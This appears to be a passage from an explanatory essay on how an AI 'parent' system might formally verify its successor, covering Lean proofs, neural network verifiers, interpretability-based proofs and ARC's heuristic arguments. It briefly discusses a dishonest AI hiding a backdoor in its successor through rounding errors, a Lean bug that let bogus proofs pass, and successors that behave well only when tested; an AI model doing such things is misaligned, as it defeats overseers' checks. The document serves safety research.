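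When a parent system finds a proof about its successor, the length of that proof is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. The November 20 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was at least 224 times longer than necessary, and nobody has shown that 76,000 lines is close to the minimum. So a very long first proof is weak evidence that the successor's design is hard to verify.

The theory of automatable proof systems allows polynomial gaps, and 17 million is only about 76,000 to the power 1.5. But the theory is about how the gap grows as problems get larger, which one pair of proofs can't show.

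The long version was also fairly quick to check. Sutherland (2026) exported it as a 61.6-gigabyte file in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One independent checker accepted the file after 28 minutes on 80 threads, and another after a little over three minutes on 64. According to Jay, compiling the source code took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, while the short version compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine.

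A shorter proof can take more computation to check. In Lean, the two-word command "by grind" starts an automated search for a proof. *Par for the Proof* (2026), which describes AI agents that shorten existing proofs, gives an example in which replacing proof text with a command like this triples the computation. The agents therefore measure the computation each candidate takes in Lean instead of counting its words.

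### Programs that AI wrote and proved

Early benchmarks were a poor guide to how quickly language models would move from proving theorems to proving programs correct. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a collection of 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write a program and a correctness proof for each. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to an SMT solver, while a Lean user usually has to supply more of the argument. On VERINA, a set of 189 Lean programming tasks from earlier that year, the best model proved its code correct only 3.6% of the time when given one attempt.

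These rates are more than a year old and don't describe current models. In February 2026 a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used C compression library, into Lean. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that the result passed the library's test suite and that the system then proved it correct for every possible input, although it had no special training in theorem proving. The main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, so the tests are still needed to check the compression itself.

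Langley argues that AI is well suited to writing proofs because the content of a valid proof hardly matters once the statement is right, so the programmer doesn't need to read it. He says the content does matter when the code changes, because somebody has to repair the proof, and when a proof is so complicated that it could use up the checker's memory.

AI reduces the first problem, since a model can write a new proof after each change, but it can make the second worse. When Buzzard tried to compile the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Shortening proofs may therefore be worth the computing it takes if a parent updates its successor every week.

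### When the theorem says something else

As proofs get cheaper, a larger share of the risk comes from errors in the statement being proved. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Xena blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's whole numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

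A mistake that makes a specification too weak is more dangerous than one that makes it impossible to prove, because the proof can succeed without exposing the mistake. Suppose a drug pump's limit is 10 milligrams per dose, and the specification says that the number stored for each dose is at most 10. If the program stores doses in grams, the checker can accept a valid proof even though the pump can deliver up to a thousand times the limit.

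Many theorems in OpenAI's release are weaker than a reader might assume. Xena counts 290 that come with Lean code, and in around 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who sees the word "Lean" may wrongly assume that the checker has confirmed the headline result.

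Some statements are too long to judge at a glance. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Understanding the theorem's statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions from Tau Ceti. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and wrote that the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is evidence because the theorem would be false if a group were missing from the list, but it would not reveal an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

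The Riemann hypothesis was a much better case. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release, using four tests from Buzzard's post:

1. The statement is the one in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined beforehand.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
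4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The fourth test guards against errors in Lean itself. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had revealed a bug that made a bogus short proof appear as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, so it mattered that other checkers agreed. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, but that Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit one without being asked to. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

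The communities also ran the checkers on an export that contained no executable code. Compiling a Lean file can run programs contained in it, so Buzzard compiles AI-generated files in a sandbox. Someone who receives a proof from an untrusted parent would need the same precaution.

### Why obvious facts can be hard to formalize

Even a correct statement may involve facts that nobody bothers to prove on paper. Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). By a theorem of Clemens Lautemann, any question a fast randomized algorithm can answer has an equivalent of the form "there are strings z₁, z₂, … such that for every string y, at least one of these tests succeeds". Fortnow found that Claude could formalize the clever part of the proof, an argument about probabilities, without much trouble except for very short inputs, which need separate treatment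 in Lean because an inequality in the argument fails.

The theorem also requires that a program can carry out the tests in polynomial time. Each test compares strings bit by bit and runs an algorithm known to be fast, so Fortnow didn't mention this step when writing up the proof in 2025. A Lean proof has to establish this step for a precisely defined machine. An alternative definition of polynomial time avoids machines by building functions from a few basic operations, but under that definition even comparing two strings bit by bit takes four helper functions and a carefully bounded recursion.

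Fortnow used his example to explain why some of OpenAI's papers on complexity classes had no Lean proofs. One of those papers showed that randomness gives no extra power to algorithms with very little memory. OpenAI released a Lean proof of that result before the post appeared, and Fortnow added the update "so maybe ignore this whole post?" The details take a lot of work, but AI can now do much of it.

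Someone still has to choose how to define the machine. A proof that a successor will stop within one second of a command depends on a model of its processor, memory and network, and will not account for any delay the model omits.

### From mathematics to successors

Success in proving mathematical theorems should carry over to proving programs correct. Lean checks both kinds of proof in the same way. For seL4, proving took about ten times as long as design and implementation, so making proofs easier to produce would reduce the largest part of the work. Most proofs about programs also need patience more than new ideas. Langley recalls spending entire days on quite simple facts, and a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis should have little difficulty with those. The verified version of zlib, which appeared months before OpenAI's mathematics release, is early evidence that this is possible.

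The reasons for doubt mostly concern the specification, which has to be written before anything can be proved. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state, using definitions that experts have examined for years, whereas a full specification of a kernel is long and changes whenever the design does. astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* concludes that more advanced AI could remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers to verifying software. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) writes that Google and Amazon have used formal methods on real systems for well over a decade, mainly to find bugs, a more modest goal than full verification.

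OpenAI could try 4,000 problems and publish results on 372, but a parent needs a proof about one particular successor, so a 9% success rate would be discouraging. However, the parent can change the successor's design when a proof attempt fails, which mathematicians can't do with the objects they study. Open problems are also far harder to prove than most facts about programs, so 9% is probably a poor forecast of the success rate for software.

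Verification is more practical for some parts of an AI system than for others. The software around a neural network, including its access controls, output filters, update installer, and the checker that approves a handoff, is ordinary code, so the evidence from zlib and seL4 applies to it directly. A parent system could now plausibly produce proofs about this software that would have taken a team of specialists many years.

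The network is also a program, and a simple one to write down, since it mostly multiplies and adds numbers. But its weights come without invariants, and nobody has expressed "never deceives its operators" as a formula over those weights. Better theorem provers may well help with the missing invariants. They can't settle whether a proposed formula captures what people mean by deception, and there is no library of expert-reviewed definitions to help answer that question.

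## Measurements of neural network verifiers

A neural network verifier tries to prove that, for every input in a given set, a network's output meets a given condition. For an image classifier, the set might contain every image that differs from a given photo by at most 1/255 in each color value, and the condition might be that the label stays the same. Researchers call this property local robustness. For a network that advises pilots, the set might cover a range of positions and speeds of an approaching aircraft, and the condition might rule out certain advice.

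Most verifiers are designed mainly for ReLU networks. A ReLU computes max(0, x), so it is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input along unchanged. Everything else in a simple ReLU network is addition and multiplication by constants, so once it is fixed which units are on, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check.

### Why finding a violation is NP-hard

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether some input makes a ReLU network violate a property is NP-complete. The problem is hard because a small ReLU network can encode a SAT problem.

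Such a network has one input between 0 and 1 for each true-or-false variable and one hidden unit for each clause. For the clause "x or not y or z", the unit computes ReLU(y − x − z). With inputs of exactly 0 or 1, this unit outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, so the sum of these units counts the false clauses. Inputs such as 0.5 could make this sum zero even when the formula is unsatisfiable, so two more units per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The clause sum and the sum of these differences can both be zero only if the formula is satisfiable, so proving that they are never both zero means proving the formula unsatisfiable. A formula with v variables and c clauses needs only c + 2v hidden units.

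A direct way to verify a network is to try both states of every undecided ReLU, meaning one whose input can be positive or negative across the input set. With k undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2ᵏ cases. Practical tools aim to prove the property without trying both states of most of these ReLUs.

### A network with two hidden units

Suppose a tiny network adjusts the dose of a drug pump using two sensor readings, a and b, each between −1 and 1. The change in dose, in milligrams, is

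y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a)

and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.2.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each unit in turn. The sum a + b lies between −2 and 2, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 2. The second outputs between 0 and 1. So y is at most 2 − 0 = 2, which is too high to prove the property. The bound is loose because the method treats the two units as independent. The first unit outputs 2 only when a = 1, and the second then outputs 1.

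A linear relaxation keeps track of this dependence by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. For inputs between −2 and 2, ReLU(a + b) never rises above (a + b)/2 + 1. The other unit has a minus sign, so it needs a line that never rises above it, and αa works for any slope α from 0 to 1. With α = 1/2,

y ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1 − a/2 = b/2 + 1 ≤ 1.5.

The slope matters, since α = 0 and α = 1 both give a bound of 2, no better than intervals. But even the best slope isn't enough here, so the verifier splits the first ReLU into two cases:

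- If a + b ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0, so y = −ReLU(a) ≤ 0.
- If a + b ≥ 0, the first unit outputs a + b. Using slope 1 for the other unit gives y ≤ a + b − a = b ≤ 1.

So y never exceeds 1, and the property holds. Both units were undecided, but checking them took two cases instead of four because only one unit was split into cases and the other was bounded with a straight line.

### From two units to millions

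The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, combines these steps. It adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound, splits a unit into cases if the bound is still too loose, and uses the condition that defines each case to tighten later bounds. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, so a GPU can handle many cases in parallel. Many verifiers first search for a counterexample by repeatedly adjusting an input toward a violation. NeuralSAT guesses the states of units and learns from conflicts, as a SAT solver does.

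The difficulty of a proof depends on how a network is written as well as on what it computes. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more of its units are undecided but every output stays the same. On a benchmark of 120 problems that includes such networks, α,β-CROWN settled every problem and PyRAT, a leading rival, settled 78%.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020, and α,β-CROWN won in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year, one of which withdrew, and that the competition had 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones, which fewer than half of the participants had voted to include.

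α,β-CROWN won the competition again in July 2026, when eleven teams entered 13 tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

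These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice for avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photo labels (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photo labels (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
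| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photo labels (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The shares don't show how often a verifier would succeed on a typical problem, because the people who propose benchmarks choose their difficulty. For CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers, they removed the images that a fast method could already verify.

Here too, a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters but could not settle 77 of 200 properties of transformers about 2,000 times smaller. One likely reason is that a small change to a photo leaves most ReLUs in the same state, so few ReLUs are undecided.

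Verifiers have improved quickly on a fixed problem. When Katz and colleagues verified the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, each property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, many in a few seconds.

### Wrong answers

A correct answer earns 10 points in the competition, and a wrong one loses 150. α,β-CROWN lost points for one answer, on a benchmark whose designers had deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT lost no points. NeuralSAT lost points for 94 answers and nnenum for 58. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 failures, partly because a bug spoiled its counterexamples.

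These counts may miss errors, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems. If a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the organizers usually find out only when another tool produces a counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, received credit for 204 "holds" answers, although it only samples and optimizes over inputs and its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound.

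The best reported result on the vision transformers has the same weakness. The tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed almost every image with a known counterexample, so it is unlikely to expose a tool that wrongly reports that properties hold. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so 123 is the safer figure.

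### The distance to a language model

The networks in Katz's 2017 work had about 13,000 parameters. By 2022 the competition included VGG-16, which has 138 million, about 10,000 times as many. VGG-16 was still the largest network in 2026, so recent growth has been in the number and variety of problems.

The language model Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many as VGG-16. It is almost seven orders of magnitude larger than the vision transformers in the table, which are closer to it in design.

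The set of inputs also grows, because the number of possible texts increases exponentially with their length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. A verifier that reads the weights can do better, but it still needs a compact description of the texts the claim covers.

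### Why transformers are harder

A transformer's attention layers compute weighted averages in which both the weights and the values being averaged depend on the input. The softmax function computes the weights from a list of scores by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Softmax and the multiplication of weights by values are both nonlinear, so fixing the state of every ReLU no longer leaves an easy problem.

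Tighter bounds on softmax help verifiers. Suppose softmax is averaging the values 0, 3 and 6, and the scores are uncertain, so each weight can be anywhere from 1 to 2 before division by the total. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, proved that the largest average occurs when some number of the highest values get their maximum weight and the rest get their minimum. Here, raising only the weight of 6 gives (0 + 3 + 12)/4 = 3.75, which is more than raising the top two weights, all three or none. For 1,000 values, a verifier therefore has to compare only about 1,000 options instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The method gives the tightest bound possible from the score ranges alone, and it improved results on small image models.

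Verifiers do not yet scale to a whole language model, as Ladner and Althoff wrote in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* in September 2026. They checked properties of GPT-2 and other open models one layer at a time, using input sets they built from examples for each layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds for attention in GPT-2's earliest layers, taking about one second per sample for the first layer. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its smallest version has 124 million parameters. Guarantees for single layers do not amount to a guarantee for the whole model unless each layer's input set contains everything the layers before it can produce.

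Many text properties are also narrower than they sound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) tests whether a model's behavior stays the same when the numbers that represent a sentence change by a limited amount. The changed numbers may not represent any real sentence. In the competition's sentence benchmark, a language model converts sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden units sorts them. The verifiers examine only the classifier. Its developers trained it to resist attacks, but α,β-CROWN still refuted 61% of the properties.

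### Networks that control machines

When a network controls a machine, its output affects its next input. Proving that a drone stays within a safe range requires following every possible state through many rounds of control. A verifier slightly overestimates the set of states in each round and starts the next round from that overestimate, so the set can grow until it includes unsafe states that the machine would never reach.

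*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2026 round, in which four tools tried 12 problems of this kind. The controllers had at most a thousand units and five hidden layers, and no property covered more than 40 seconds of operation. The tools solved the easier problems in seconds. For example, all four proved that a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes.

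Verifying a four-rotor drone was much harder. The tool CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the drone reaches the right altitude within five seconds and stays there. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, needed almost an hour and had to split the starting conditions into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers narrowed each starting range to a hundredth of its width.

No tool proved that a docking spacecraft keeps to its speed limit for 40 seconds, although simulations suggest that it does. The tools verified and refuted essentially the same cases as in 2025, but JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

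### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Certified training computes bounds on the network's worst-case output during training and adjusts the weights to improve both those bounds and the ordinary results.

Training a controller using whole sets of states can make it much easier to verify. One ARCH-COMP problem has two controllers of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle, one trained this way and one with standard training. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the standard controller but only 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach was six times faster on the set-trained controller, and JuliaReach could verify only that one.

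The cost is accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers with certified training, which α,β-CROWN then tried to verify on 10,000 test images each:

| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Proved correct and robust | Undecided after 1,000 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
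| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Requiring robustness to changes of 8/255 therefore lowers accuracy by almost 40 percentage points, and the proofs cover only about a third of the images.

The wide network is more accurate than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN could prove less about it. It may still be the more robust of the two, because its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6% if the undecided images are counted, while the standard network's is at most 72.6%. A parent that requires proofs might therefore reject the better successor.

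### Randomized smoothing

Another approach, randomized smoothing, scales to large networks because it uses only their outputs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analyzed it in 2019. A program adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the answer when the majority is large.

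Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a probability of at least p, where p is greater than one half. Then no change to the input smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p), measured as straight-line distance, can alter the result. A normal variable has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so the guarantee covers changes up to about 1.16.

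The program can only estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee is statistical. If the network gives the same answer on all of 100,000 noisy copies of an input, one can be 99.9% confident that the answer is stable up to about 3.8σ. Ten times as many samples would raise this radius only to about 4.35σ. At the same confidence level, certifying a million inputs could produce up to a thousand false certificates on average. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed system, so whoever deploys the successor would have to run the network many times for each answer.

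### Rounding errors

Most verifiers analyze networks as if arithmetic were exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The same network can therefore give different outputs on machines that add numbers in different orders.

Differences in rounding can invalidate a proof. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs that changed a network's answer even though a verifier had reported that none existed. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network with a hidden backdoor that a verifier missed because of rounding. A dishonest AI system could hide a similar backdoor in its successor.

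Rounding also complicates the competition's scoring. In 2026 the organizers checked every proposed counterexample with one fixed version of the software. If an output came within 0.0001 of violating the property but didn't violate it, the tool that proposed the counterexample kept its points, but the organizers didn't use the result as evidence against tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that no test of borderline cases is independent of the software that runs the network.

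PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. A parent could also require a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error, or deploy a network that uses only integers, as the proof-of-inference system Sable does.

### Certificates for networks

VNN-COMP requires a tool that reports a violation to supply a counterexample, but a tool that reports that a property holds doesn't have to supply any evidence. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal. In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues published a method for producing such proofs.

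For the drug pump network, a certificate would list the ReLU that the verifier split and the slope used in each case, 0 in one and 1 in the other. A checker could confirm both inequalities with exact fractions, without searching for the split or the slopes. The certificate needs an entry for every final case, so it gets long if the verifier had to split many units. Exact checking would catch the verifier's rounding errors, but not the deployed network's.

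### Which properties verifiers can prove

Most proofs in these competitions establish local robustness or show that a number stays within bounds. Some of these bounds are useful in practice. For example, α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 questions about whether a network's plans for running a power grid stay close enough to physical limits, such as the capacity of a transmission line.

Local robustness is much weaker than safety. A network is locally robust if its answer stays the same for all inputs close to a given one, even if that answer is wrong. A successor that gave the same harmful advice to every user would be perfectly robust. A proof of robustness also covers only inputs near the ones somebody chose to check, and a general-purpose successor will receive many others.

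Verifiers can sometimes check every possible input, but the published successes involve small networks with few input variables. In one competition benchmark, tools must determine whether a safety rule holds in every state of a simple machine, within fixed limits. Several tools solved all 12 problems, which involved networks with two to six input variables and at most about 4,000 parameters.

A parent might also want to prove that a successor's outputs never differ from a trusted network's by more than a certain amount. The competition's new specification format can express this because it lets one property refer to several networks. Such a proof would suit a replacement meant to do the same job faster or more cheaply. A more capable successor should sometimes give different answers, and the parent would need another specification for those cases.

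## Proofs built from an understanding of how a network works

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN treats every ReLU network in much the same way, whatever it has learned to do. Someone who knows how a particular network reaches its answers might be able to write a much shorter proof about it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and internal activity, what algorithm it carries out.

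### One fact about the weights

Suppose a network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. It gives each number t a positive weight w(t), adds up the weights of equal numbers, and returns the number with the highest total. For the input 5, 9, 9, 2 it compares w(5), 2w(9) and w(2).

One way to prove that the network always works is to run it on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) inputs. Another is to check that each of the 64 weights is at least four times the one before, which takes 63 comparisons. If m is the largest number in the input, every smaller number has at most a quarter of m's weight. A smaller number can appear at most three times, so its total is at most three-quarters of w(m), and the network returns m. For lists of ten numbers there are about 10¹⁸ inputs, but 63 comparisons are still enough if each weight is at least ten times the one before.

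If the weights only double at each step, the argument fails when m appears once and m − 1 appears two or three times, which happens for 23,688 of the four-number inputs. The same 63 comparisons then guarantee an accuracy of only 99.86%. Running the network on the remaining inputs would show whether it answers them correctly, and would take about 0.14% of the computation needed to run it on every input.

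### Proofs about 151 small transformers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on real transformers that had learned the same task. They trained 151 networks with one attention layer each from different random starting points, and the networks got 99.92% of inputs right on average. They worked out the mechanism in one network and confirmed it in the others. Attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, and the network copies whatever it attends to.

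Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each combines a computation with a theorem that, for any network of this design, the computation never returns more than the network's true accuracy. Proving a bound for a new network therefore requires only running the computation on it. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
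| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers together | 2 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate a minor part of the network | 2 × 10⁶ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the approximation error | 2 × 10⁶ | 0.0003% |

The second strategy works because, in a network of this kind, correct answers on certain simple inputs imply correct answers on the more varied inputs built from the same numbers. It needs about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. The last bound guarantees correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

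Even the 95.3% bound allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers, although the networks make about 13,000 on average. That may be acceptable for a claim about typical performance, but a proof that a successor never does something forbidden must rule out every instance.

### The unexplained residue

The weak bounds come mostly from parts of the network that no explanation covers. Attention in these transformers depends on a product of several matrices. A single simple pattern, "attend more to larger numbers", accounts for almost all of that product and is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Multiplying the matrices out takes a lot of compute, so Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix first. Each simplification leaves a small error, and the proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than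 the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless.

If 10,000 errors are each 0.001 in size, their total could be as large as 10, but it is usually around 0.1 if their signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks the cancellation has no short explanation.

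They also failed to shorten the part of the proof about copying, whose mechanism they didn't fully understand. But where the real network was closer to the simplified one, the bounds were tighter for proofs of the same length. So understanding shortens proofs, at least for networks this small.

### Later extensions

In 2025 Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that had learned group operations, such as combining rotations. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation of the mechanism gave Wu's team a tighter bound for the same length of proof. People had to devise each of these proofs by hand, which is another difficulty the 2026 paper tries to address.

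The proof starts from a crosscoder, a tool that learns to reconstruct a network's activity in many layers from one list of features, few of which are active at a time. It then bounds the reconstruction error layer by layer. If the error is at most ε after one layer, it is at most Kε + δ after the next, where K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference and δ is the new error the layer adds. With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the bound passes 10 after ten layers.

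For a small language model that writes simple stories, this method gave meaningful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model. Part of δ comes from features that interact at the same neuron. Penalizing these interactions raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. That makes the network easier to describe one feature at a time, but the full proof is still not feasible.

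Proofs can also keep researchers from being misled by their own explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. In a compact proof, a wrong explanation makes the bound looser, but the bound still holds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses such proofs to score an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove properties of small circuits that a program finds inside a network. This works only on networks that the verifier can handle.

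### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, wants to use explanations without requiring proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* introduced ARC's heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. A heuristic argument would put the sum of the 10,000 errors near 0.1. The estimate can be wrong, and a further argument can change it.

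This approach also differs from testing. Suppose a simple heuristic argument puts the average output of a circuit with n input bits at zero, but someone tries a hundred inputs and the circuit outputs 1 on all of them. A tester would estimate the average at 1. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the right estimate as 100/2ⁿ, because nothing yet connects the inputs tried to the others. If the circuit always outputs 1, there should be a structural reason, and the estimate should change once someone supplies it. This caution is useful when checking a successor that might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. The explanation doesn't have to be readable by people, and it may be as long as the network itself.

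### The no-coincidence conjecture

The approach works only if there is an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output.

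Take a reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros. If C behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P, so the chance that none did would be about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 20, that is about one in 10^455,000.

The conjecture says that some polynomial-time checker V, given a circuit and a proposed explanation π, meets two conditions:

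- For every circuit that has property P, there is an explanation of polynomial length that V accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such explanation.

P holds when a circuit never does a certain thing, and deciding whether it holds is coNP-hard. If V also had to reject every circuit that lacks P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Without that requirement, the conjecture could hold even if some safe circuits have no short proof of safety. Those circuits would still have short explanations that a program could check.

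Acceptance by V would guarantee less than a proof does, though. Some circuits leave the first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n with no visible pattern. For these, only 2ⁿ essentially different cases matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P, so about 37% of the circuits have the property by chance. V has to accept all of those. If nothing short distinguishes them from the rest, it also accepts the other 63%, which are unsafe. The 99% condition doesn't prevent this, because such circuits are a tiny share of all circuits. For a handoff, the explanation would ideally give a probability of failure as well as a yes or no.

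### Attempts to settle the conjecture

Refuting the conjecture would settle a major open problem by showing that NP ≠ coNP, provided that most random circuits lack P, as researchers expect. If NP equaled coNP, short proofs of P would serve as the explanations and the conjecture would hold. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the usual axioms of set theory, and so impossible to prove from them. Its reason is that nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck.

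Researchers have therefore mostly tested whether the statement captures the idea. An early version used the property "always outputs 1", but a checker could satisfy that version by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. In a reply to objections, Jacob Hilton of ARC explains that small coincidences can happen for no reason. Ten bits can specify about a thousand statements, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by accident.

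*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a version for neural networks. Very wide random networks behave like random functions when their activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU doesn't meet this condition because its output is never negative. The paper leaves open whether the new version is true.

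### Estimating rare failures

Suppose a successor will handle a billion requests, and one in a hundred million leads to disaster. That means about ten disasters, but a million random tests would have a 99% chance of finding none.

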